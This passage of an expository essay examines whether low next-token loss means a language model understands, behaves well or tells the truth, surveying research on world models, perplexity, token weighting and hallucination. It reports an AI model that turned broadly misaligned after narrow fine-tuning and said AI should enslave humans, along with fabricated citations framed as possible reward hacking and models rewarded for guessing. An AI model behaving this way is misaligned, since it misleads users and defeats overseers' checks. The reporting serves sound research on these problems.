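In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance.

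Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit model behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. Another explanation is that a search for formulas will produce a different, strange result each time if the predictions are bad. The researchers tested the method on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered the correct law. But the orbit model had to infer the masses from motion. It clearly failed to transfer, and the odd formulas add little to the evidence for that.

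The same researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned a model trained on Othello moves to reconstruct the board, its boards often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the correct set of legal next moves. Predicting a legal move requires no more than that. They also fine-tuned models on small tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and measured whether two games that had reached the same board received the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer, the usual design for language models, scored 0.703 after learning to predict moves and 0.708 without that training. Four other kinds of network improved with the training, so next-token prediction alone doesn't explain the transformer's result.

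Vafa explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the study was about whether models have moved from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they can. Two papers from 2026 are relevant to the second question.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the original model tokenized coordinates. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training it had no information about which bins were adjacent. By the end, it had learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could not have calculated gravity. The researchers therefore gave their own models coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise during training to make the models more stable.

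What these models learned depended on how many earlier positions they could see. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the shape of the ellipse from the model's internal numbers almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The models that saw more positions also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the smallest prediction error in this experiment would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's method, which fits an ellipse, over Newton's, which calculates the force.

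These models minimised the squared distance between predicted and actual positions, not next-token loss, though the same thing could happen with either loss. The researchers also limited the models to two positions because they knew Newton's law needs only two. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know which limit to choose.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to next-token prediction, but trained the model to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant throughout an orbit, as well as its position. This extra task improved the model's forecasts with the same orbits and the same number of training steps, even though the part of the model that predicted angular momentum wasn't used to make them. This gives some support to Marblestone's idea that additional training signals help. However, the researchers also warn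 that a model can get better at reading off physical quantities without making more reliable long-range forecasts.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The same uncertainty affects a model's values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure programs and did not warn the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, and on a selected set of questions it gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security.

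At least two kinds of model would fit the insecure code equally well. One has a narrow habit of writing insecure programs, and the other writes them as part of a general tendency to harm users. Both could give the same probabilities to every token in the training examples, and so have the same loss. They would differ on questions about medicine or politics, but such questions, like "abaa", are absent from training.

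Soligo, Turner and colleagues later investigated why training leads to the general tendency. They fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice and, in some runs, added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. With the penalty, a model learned to give bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, so the narrow solution exists. Without it, the model misbehaved broadly. The broad solution achieved a low loss with a smaller change to the model's parameters, and random changes to those parameters affected it less.

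That second property is close to the flatness that Liu, Xie and colleagues measured. In their experiments, flatter models were more useful, but here the more stable solution was more harmful. Inductive bias can therefore lead to a simple general rule even when that rule is unwanted.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a different solution by varying the learning schedule, which controls the size of the training steps. They found no strong examples of runs that behaved better in general with a similar or lower training loss. This fits Du's finding that ordinary changes to training make little difference at equal loss. A developer who wants the narrow solution will probably have to change the objective or the data, because a lower loss on the same examples won't distinguish between the two solutions.

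### Telling equal-loss models apart

The most direct test is to put the models in new situations. Rule-breaking prompts separated Reizinger's models, and questions about other subjects exposed the misalignment in Betley's. But it is hard to know which situations to test. Testing the insecure-code model only on code would have revealed its bad programming but missed the misalignment.

Further training can reveal differences that a model's current answers don't show. In the Othello study, networks that made better use of the board in Vafa and colleagues' test also did better when fine-tuned on practical questions, such as which player had more pieces. But the model also learns from this training. With enough examples, it could learn Newton's law during the test, so researchers have to use few examples and compare the model with an untrained one.

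Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Zhang and colleagues recorded these while a model read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use them to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. A developer could use such predictions to decide what to test.

However, a probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with programs that control simulated machines. In one case, they gave a program a perfect description of a pole balanced on a cart and added errors to its predictions of what would happen next. Probes still recovered the state of the pole and cart perfectly, but the program performed worse.

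They also found trained programs that performed well despite predicting the future poorly. They removed the parts of one program that estimate rewards and choose actions, and made it plan using only its predictions. When it worked from images, its performance dropped sharply on two of the three machines, so the removed parts had been making up for the bad predictions. High scores alone would not have revealed this, just as the orbit model's low loss did not reveal what it had failed to learn.

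Before relying on any of these tests, developers could try them on models whose differences they already know. They could train pairs of models with equal loss, giving one model a narrow bad habit and the other a broad one, and have testers examine them without knowing which is which. If the testers couldn't tell them apart, finding no problem in a new model would be very weak evidence that it has none.

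## Which errors does an average over tokens hide?

A model can fail on prompts that ordinary text never contains. It can also fail on the text used to measure its loss while barely changing that loss. Critics blame the equal weighting of tokens, which averages an error on a crucial token over the whole text.

### One wrong bit in ten thousand

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that this can happen to a model that seems to have mastered a copying task. The model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to write out the same string.

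Suppose the model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least c, where c > 1/2. According to the theorem, for every sufficiently large length there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly, although its average loss on that string is at most slightly above −ln c. If the model is certain of every bit of the first string, its average loss on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

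The proof changes a single bit in a very long string. It uses a result by Pasten and colleagues, who showed that a Transformer gives nearly the same probabilities for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of places. One bit is a small enough fraction, so when given the altered string, the model writes out the original. Its loss on the altered bit is high, but the average divides that loss by the length of the string.

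Suppose a model copies 10,000 bits and gives each a probability of 0.999. Its average loss is 0.0010 nats. If one bit changes and the model gives the new bit a probability of 0.001, the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats, but the average rises only to 0.0017.

The theorem covers Transformers that read from left to right and whose position encodings meet a technical condition, as most current ones do. It also assumes that the model always outputs the most probable bit and never assigns a bit a probability of exactly zero. The result can extend to models that sample bits from their predicted probabilities, if errors are rare enough that the model usually gets a whole string right.

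Veličković and colleagues also proved that if the loss on the original goes to zero, the training signal from the wrongly copied strings fades as they get longer. Training on the average loss would then do very little to correct the mistake.

However, the theorem shows only that such strings exist, and nobody can check that a real model copies an endless string. The error also remains visible in the total loss, which rises from 10.0 to 16.9 nats in the example, and is hidden only when that total is divided by the string's length. A program that compressed the altered string with this model would need about ten extra bits, however long the string was.

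Veličković and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's general language models, and a small Transformer trained only to copy. They compared strings of 0s with strings of the same length that ended in a single 1. As the strings got longer, both models' probabilities for the two kinds of string became more alike. The probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the losses on the two kinds moved closer together.

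Gemma's results were noisy because it counts badly and sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its answer too early. A long run of zeros followed by a one also tests counting as much as copying. The experiment supports the mechanism in the proof, but it gives little idea of how often that mechanism occurs in ordinary documents.

### When the more accurate model has the higher loss

The same paper argues that averaging is only part of the problem. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gives every answer it chooses the same probability, c. If it is right in a fraction a of cases, then

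loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The first term comes from its right answers and the second from its wrong ones. The table applies the formula to three models.

| Model | Accuracy (a) | Confidence (c) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Same answers, lower confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The overconfident model makes fewer mistakes than the cautious one but has a higher loss. Its wrong answers have a loss of 4.61 nats each and contribute 0.55 nats to the average, while its right answers contribute only 0.01. To match the cautious model's loss, it would need an accuracy of 89.3 per cent at this confidence, or 92.8 per cent at a confidence of 0.999.

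A model can also lower its loss while getting worse at the task. A model with an accuracy of 90 per cent and a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.55. If its accuracy falls to 80 per cent and its confidence rises to 0.80, its loss falls to 0.50, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

The loss is still arguably fair in the first comparison, because overconfidence is a fault. The overconfident model's probabilities imply one wrong answer in a hundred, but it gets twelve wrong. Someone who used those probabilities to decide which answers to check would check too few. In the third row, the model gives the same answers with probabilities that match its record, and its loss is lower by 0.19 nats, which is the penalty for overconfidence.

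The penalty doesn't matter to someone who will act on every answer without looking at the probabilities. That person should choose the overconfident model, but the cautious one has the lower loss. A developer could often solve this by rescaling the model's probabilities before comparing losses, since this needn't change any of its answers.

Real models are more confident in some answers than in others, so Veličković and colleagues also trained a Transformer to judge whether the number of ones in a string of bits was odd or even. They saved a copy every 100 training steps and compared each copy's loss with its accuracy. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, the correlation was −0.94, so a lower loss strongly predicted higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with a higher loss tended to be more accurate. The copy that was most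 accurate on the long strings had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident.

The researchers chose this task because the rule is simple and Transformers are known to have trouble applying it to longer strings, so the result probably exaggerates how often comparing losses leads to choosing the wrong model. But developers can't always test a model on the kind of material its users will give it, and the experiment suggests that they should trust such comparisons less when the material is unfamiliar.

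### Tokens that depend on distant text

An average over a long document can easily hide failures. Researchers have often used low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model can understand them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) tested three models built for long inputs and found that their perplexity was inconsistent with their performance on most tasks. Llama 2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens, had a similar perplexity.

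Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, explain this with a test that asks a model to find a number in one line of a very long list. Most of the expected answer repeats the question's wording, so a model could predict those words without reading the list. Only the number depends on distant text. Perplexity on the number was strongly related to success at the task, while perplexity on the other words had almost no relation to it.

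Suppose 50 tokens in a 1,000-token passage depend on something much earlier. One model uses the earlier text and gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.5, while another gives each only 0.05. This difference raises the second model's average loss by 0.115 nats relative to the first's. But if the second model's loss is 0.15 nats lower on each of the other 950 tokens, perhaps because it has learned the writer's style, its average loss will still be lower overall.

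Fang and colleagues find the important tokens in ordinary text by having a strong model predict each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last few thousand tokens. They keep a token if the full text raises its log probability by more than 2 nats, making it at least 7.4 times as probable. They also require a probability of at least 13.5 per cent with the full text, because some tokens are nearly impossible to predict either way. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens depended this strongly on distant text.

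Their replacement measure, LongPPL, is the perplexity on only the selected tokens. The table shows how well it correlates with scores on three long-text tests.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

This is strong evidence that averaging over the wrong tokens caused much of the failure, because LongPPL uses the same logarithmic score. But the result depends heavily on the choice of weights. When the researchers gave tokens gradually increasing weights instead of keeping some and dropping the rest, the correlations weakened to −0.43, −0.21 and −0.17.

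LongPPL also measures one particular ability, the use of distant context. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested it on different ways of writing out reasoning, in texts too short to need that ability. With Gemma 3 4B, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

### When a few tokens dominate the mean

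A few errors can also have too much influence on the average. In the drug-dose example, one token out of ten accounted for most of the loss. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) found that such tokens can make a model look worse even when its writing has, if anything, improved. CE stands for cross-entropy, another name for the loss.

A small model trained on simple children's stories served as the teacher for other models of the same size. One student learned to match all the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Another learned from only the teacher's five most probable tokens at each position. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded 200 story continuations from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

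| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded by 5% of tokens | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top five tokens | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student that learned from five tokens had the worst mean loss but the highest grade. This is probably because it rarely writes strange words, which improves its stories, but gives very low probabilities to unusual words in stories it didn't write, which raises its loss. Its lead in grade over the other student was statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher was within the margin of error. All the grades were low, and no person graded the stories.

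Across 18 saved copies of ordinary models that differed in size and training settings, mean loss had a correlation of −0.98 with the grades. Across 15 copies of the teacher and its students, the correlation was only −0.22, compared with −0.94 for median loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that the mean becomes unreliable when training improves typical predictions but worsens the rarest ones.

The same thing happened when they taught a model 120 invented facts without deliberately changing the targets. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the training data, the mean loss on test questions rose by 60 per cent, but accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. Many of the highest losses came from fill-in-the-blank questions on which the model wrote a question mark, even though it could answer differently worded questions about the same facts.

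Choosing by the median would also have been a mistake here, because it was lowest after the twelfth pass, while the mean and the test accuracy were both best after the fourth. Half of the tokens can get arbitrarily worse without changing the median, so it can hide the errors that worry critics most. On the ward instruction, the median would stay at 0.105 nats even if the model gave the correct dose a probability of one in a million.

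Guo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean, the median and the loss exceeded by 5 per cent of tokens. If the same model does best on all three, the choice of summary matters little. Otherwise, developers have to decide whether typical or rare errors matter more for the model's intended use.

### What shrinking a model damages

Developers also use perplexity to check whether shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run has damaged it. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) shrank Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. Four of the methods store the model's parameters less precisely, and the last two in the table remove half of the parameters. The classification tasks include judging the sentiment of a sentence, and the numerical ones mostly require finding and combining figures from financial reports.

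| Method | Perplexity on encyclopedia text | Classification score | Numerical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Ranking the six methods by perplexity gives the correct order for classification. For numerical questions, the ranking makes one serious error by placing GPTQ above AWQ, although GPTQ lost 5.5 points and AWQ only 1.7. Their per-token loss differs by only 0.017 nats. Perplexity still identifies the best method and the two worst, and its rank correlation with the numerical scores is 0.83. It would be a useful first check, but a bank that relied on it to choose between GPTQ and AWQ would get the model that is worse at calculations.

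A single perplexity score also can't show which abilities a model has lost. Pruning with Wanda lowered the classification score by 19 points and the numerical score by 41. However, Ye and colleagues measured perplexity only on encyclopedia text, which may contain too little financial calculation to reveal the damage, so averaging may not be the main reason perplexity hides it.

Most of these methods use a small sample of text to decide what to preserve in the model. When the researchers replaced the encyclopedia sample with financial tasks, SparseGPT regained 8.6 of the 18.3 points it had lost on numerical questions. Ordinary web text gave no consistent improvement. The financial sample helped because the researchers had chosen it to match the model's intended use.

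### Giving tokens different weights

Developers can build such decisions into training by multiplying the loss on each token by a weight. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) began by tracking the loss on individual tokens as they trained a small model on mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably on only 26 per cent of tokens. It was already low on 51 per cent, stayed high on 11 per cent and rose on 12 per cent.

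They then trained a reference model on a small collection of high-quality mathematics. For each token on the web pages, they subtracted the reference model's loss from that of the model in training. A large difference suggests that the token is learnable but the model hasn't learned it yet. They trained on the 60 per cent of tokens with the largest differences and gave the rest a weight of zero. The model's average score on nine mathematics tests was 38.1 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent after ordinary training on the same pages.

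Much of that gain probably came from the high-quality collection of mathematics that people had selected. This collection influenced the choice of tokens, but the ordinary model had no access to it. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the web pages themselves, selecting tokens still helped, but the best gain was only 3.3 points, on a slightly different set of tests.

Late in pretraining, *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to tokens that a reference model, already trained with reinforcement learning, predicts better than the base model does. Many of these are words that connect steps in an argument, such as "Therefore" and "So". The method raised scores on ten benchmarks by 3 per cent on average, and a gain of more than 2 per cent remained after post-training.

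Huang and colleagues also show that weighting the loss can change the probabilities a model is trained to give. In the example where 70 per cent of writers put "sofa" and the rest "couch", suppose training doubles the loss on "couch". The weighted loss is then lowest when the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or 0.54, instead of the correct 0.7. This doesn't happen if the weight depends only on the preceding text, because both words then get the same weight. A developer could therefore give extra weight to every place where a drug dose comes next without distorting the probabilities of the doses.

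Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) point out in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* that equal weights would lead to the true probabilities if data were unlimited. With limited data, different weights can help a model learn what its developers care about, though other abilities may suffer. In one experiment, they trained a model only on the fifth of tokens for which distant text made the most difference. It scored 46.5 on LongBench, compared with 44.4 for equal weights, but its score on MMLU's short questions was 60.2, compared with 63.4. A different way of choosing tokens avoided the drop on MMLU but produced a smaller gain on LongBench.

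Fang and colleagues had similarly uneven results when they gave extra weight to tokens that depended on distant text. In their best case, accuracy at finding a line in a long list rose from 24 to 46 per cent, but the score on LongBench rose only from 26.9 to 28.2.

### Better weights or another proxy?

*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea that training should concentrate on a model's worst errors. It compares this idea with three others by fine-tuning models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for one model, which scored 14.6 before fine-tuning.

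| Method | Tokens with the most weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | All equal | 15.5 |
| Focal loss | Those the model predicts badly | 3.3 |
| DFT | Those the model predicts well | 29.3 |
| TrimSFT | Those in between | 31.8 |

Concentrating on badly predicted tokens nearly destroyed the model's ability. Such a token may be a crucial step, but it may also be an unusual choice of words, a mistake in the solution or something too difficult for the model to learn yet. All of these can produce a high loss, so a high loss is a poor guide to which errors matter.

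DFT's success is more awkward for defenders of the standard loss. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token, which has the same effect on training as rewarding the probability itself. That reward is the improper score that would push a model to give "sofa" a probability of 1. Here it produced much better answers than the proper score, presumably because answering a mathematics question requires one good solution, not the true frequencies of different wordings.

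None of these experiments measured how important a token was to a person. The researchers used substitutes, such as another model's confidence or the effect of distant text, and judged the results by benchmark scores. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) uses word statistics instead. TF-IDF, a standard search-engine formula, gives a high value to words that are frequent in one document but rare in others. This formula needs no second model, but it would normally give a low value to "not", a common word that can reverse the meaning of a medical instruction.

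Even giving a token zero weight, which removes it from training, depends on a substitute of this kind. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses a classifier to leave out tokens that could give a model dangerous abilities. This worked better than leaving out whole documents, and the advantage grew with larger models. But the classifier finds tokens related to dangerous knowledge, which the paper acknowledges aren't exactly the tokens that produce the ability.

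Token weighting therefore partly satisfies critics. It shows that equal weights are a choice, and often a poor one for a particular purpose. But the loss still counts whatever the author wrote as correct, which critics also object to, and somebody still has to decide how serious each error would be.

Developers must settle on one weighting of the tokens to train a model, but not to evaluate it. They could record the loss on every token of a test text and report separate averages for numbers, names, negations and tokens that depend on distant text. A hospital and a publisher could then weight the same averages differently and choose different models.

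## Does low loss make a model truthful?

A model can achieve low loss by learning to repeat a false claim. Suppose that 70 per cent of the texts containing "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" continue with "visible", a popular myth, and the other 30 per cent continue with "invisible", which is true. A model has the lowest possible average loss on this word, 0.61 nats, when it gives "visible" a probability of 0.7 and "invisible" 0.3. When it completes the sentence, it then repeats the myth 70 per cent of the time, or every time if it always outputs the most probable word. A model that gave "invisible" a probability of 0.99 and "visible" 0.01 would have an average loss of 3.23 nats, more than five times as high.

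However, a model can learn to tell sources apart, just as it can learn to tell British writers from American ones. Suppose a quarter of these texts are reference books and the rest are websites, and that 96 per cent of the books but only 8 per cent of the websites state the truth. The truth still appears in 30 per cent of the texts. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can lower its average loss to 0.25 nats, and it will give the truth a probability of 0.96 when the text resembles a reference book. A user who writes a prompt in that style will usually get the right answer.

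Telling sources apart often helps a model give true answers, because some kinds of source are much more accurate than others. But the model would still repeat a mistake that all the reference books contained. A casually worded question may also resemble a website more than a book, which could lead the model to give a less accurate answer.

### Popular falsehoods and larger models

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat such myths. They wrote 817 questions, on subjects including health, law, finance and politics, that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. They tested several models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best model answered truthfully 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on other language tasks.

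Larger models usually predict text better, so better prediction was associated with worse answers on these questions. We would expect this if models learn the false answers from their training text, since a model too weak to have learned a myth can't repeat it. The result is weak evidence about ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects on which people are often wrong. They suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would improve truthfulness more than making them larger.

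According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), post-training has since reduced how often models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That improvement came from additional training signals, so it doesn't show that lower loss makes a base model more truthful. Models can also still make up falsehoods when there is no popular one to repeat.

### Why a model invents a birthday

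When a model produces a plausible falsehood, researchers call it a hallucination. Kalai and his co-authors asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Pretraining on next-token loss rewards a model for guessing birthdays it doesn't know, because people who write "she was born on" generally know the date and go on to give it. A model that knows nothing about the person does best by spreading its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year, which gives a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If it instead put 99 per cent of its probability on "I don't know" and divided the rest evenly among the dates, its loss would be 10.5 nats.

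Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result, assuming that the training text contains no errors. A model could then avoid all mistakes by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting memorised passages, but it would predict new text badly. A model with exactly the true probabilities would also make no mistakes, but no finite body of text is large enough to learn them all from.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from ordinary text and half are errors chosen at random from all the plausible ones. If there are E possible errors, a language model can take the test by labelling a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. The theorem relates its mistakes on the test to the false statements it writes:

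share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of test answers that are wrong) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in real text.

The factor of two arises because each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model labels an error valid only if it writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. The model can also mislabel true statements as errors. Suppose 30 per cent of real text consists of statements below the threshold. These make up 15 per cent of the test, and the model mislabels them all. If δ is zero, the model also puts 30 per cent of its own probability below the threshold. The true statements there can each have a probability of at most 1/E, or V/E in total, so the rest of the 30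 per cent must be on false statements.

The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. For one person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364 every time, so it labels every date an error and gets half the test wrong. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent, and the model is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7 per cent. With spelling, a good model can easily separate valid text from errors, so the minimum error rate is close to zero.

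Models can also make errors when the question contains all the information they need. Asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", but the word has only one. Counting letters is awkward for models because they process tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly, so a better model can avoid this kind of error.

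### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and his co-authors use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a base model will have to guess. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The estimated chance that the next bird will belong to a species not in the notebook is then 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays mentioned in a training corpus appear exactly once, about 20 per cent of future mentions will concern people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

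Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version. The 2025 paper extends it to cover questions and answers of "I don't know". If s is the share of training examples that appear once and N is the number of examples, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The correction terms matter when there is little data. With s at 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 19 per cent for a billion examples, but only 8 per cent for a million. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly above s, so the theorem doesn't understate the problem by much in its setting.

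That setting is narrow because the facts have to be arbitrary, with no pattern a model could use to infer them, and the mix of questions has to match the training text. The error rate will be lower than the formula suggests if users ask mostly about celebrities, and higher if they ask about obscure people.

Invented references don't fit the explanation well. Authors, libraries and other papers tend to mention a publication many times, so few titles should appear only once, yet language models are notorious for making up references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the work published in *Nature*, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. The theorem sets a minimum error rate, and models can make more errors for other reasons.

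### Fewer falsehoods from worse probabilities

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on models small enough to control. These very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, were trained on samples of 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This gradual increase is consistent with the theorem because the models also became less well calibrated, which lowers the minimum share of false statements.

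The researchers then made calibration worse on purpose. They fine-tuned larger models on invented biographies, using ordinary next-token loss, and repeated some biographies several times. In one run, about 28 per cent of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the rate of false statements from one model, T5-Small, by roughly 40 per cent. Miao and Kearns think the model became overconfident about the repeated facts, so it wrote those more often and guessed less.

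Without the repetition, further training slowly improved the model's ability to recall facts when prompted, but did little to reduce its high rate of false statements. With the repetition, recall stopped improving.

The method worked less well on two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current language models. Repeating facts late in training made these models produce more false statements, and repeating them at the start reduced the rate of false statements by only 8 to 10 per cent. The method could also make a model state the repeated facts where they are unwanted. Still, the experiments support the theory's most surprising implication, that a model can become more truthful as its probabilities become less accurate.

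Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a related trade-off. For many classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples can avoid invalid output only by failing to produce the full range of valid output.

*Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often it does so. In one form of Kalai and Vempala's theorem, an error term grows with the size of the corpus, so the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the corpus is large enough. A stronger assumption about the probabilities of facts removes that growth. Whether a huge corpus could prevent hallucination therefore depends partly on assumptions that are hard to check for real text.

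### Calibration before and after post-training

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain. Next-token loss encourages calibration because it is a proper score. For instance, the overconfident model that was right 88 per cent of the time could lower its loss by reducing its confidence to 0.88, without changing any of its answers.

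Kalai and colleagues use the same idea to explain why δ should be small after pretraining. They imagine multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling so the total is still one. The slope of the loss with respect to this factor has magnitude δ. So if δ isn't zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, and training is good at finding such simple improvements.

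Calibration requires very little knowledge. A model that gives every day of the year the same probability is calibrated about birthdays. In pretraining, calibration also concerns what people write. If people write "visible" in 70% of sentences about whether the Great Wall can be seen from space, a model that gives the word a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated about those sentences, but it still favours a false statement.

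In 2023, OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards, they matched less closely. Further training can therefore damage a useful property of a base model. But choosing among four letters is much simpler than writing a biography, in which the model could make dozens of separate mistakes.

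By the theorem, a model that never hallucinated would have to be a badly calibrated predictor of text, because it would say "I don't know" in places where writers give an answer. A model that answers only when it is sufficiently likely to be right would serve users better. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train such a model, with a threshold that the user can change. At a threshold of 75 per cent, at least three quarters of the answers the model gives should be correct. If it had answered the questions it declined, fewer than three quarters of those answers should have been correct.

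Post-training can also lead models to invent things more often. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open-weight models at several stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent after post-training. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained models. Among the base models, it reduced fabrication in the original three but increased it in a fourth that was added later.

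The low figure for base models is weak evidence that they are more truthful, because post-trained models cite more sources and so have more chances to invent one. Naboulsi thinks rewards in training may have caused the increase, but considers this unproven, since the models may have been following an instruction to provide citations.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and his co-authors also blame the way developers test finished models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than admitting ignorance. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may select for guessing without intending to.

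The 2026 version tests this with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with and without this check. The penalised score subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalised score | Penalised score with check |
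|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
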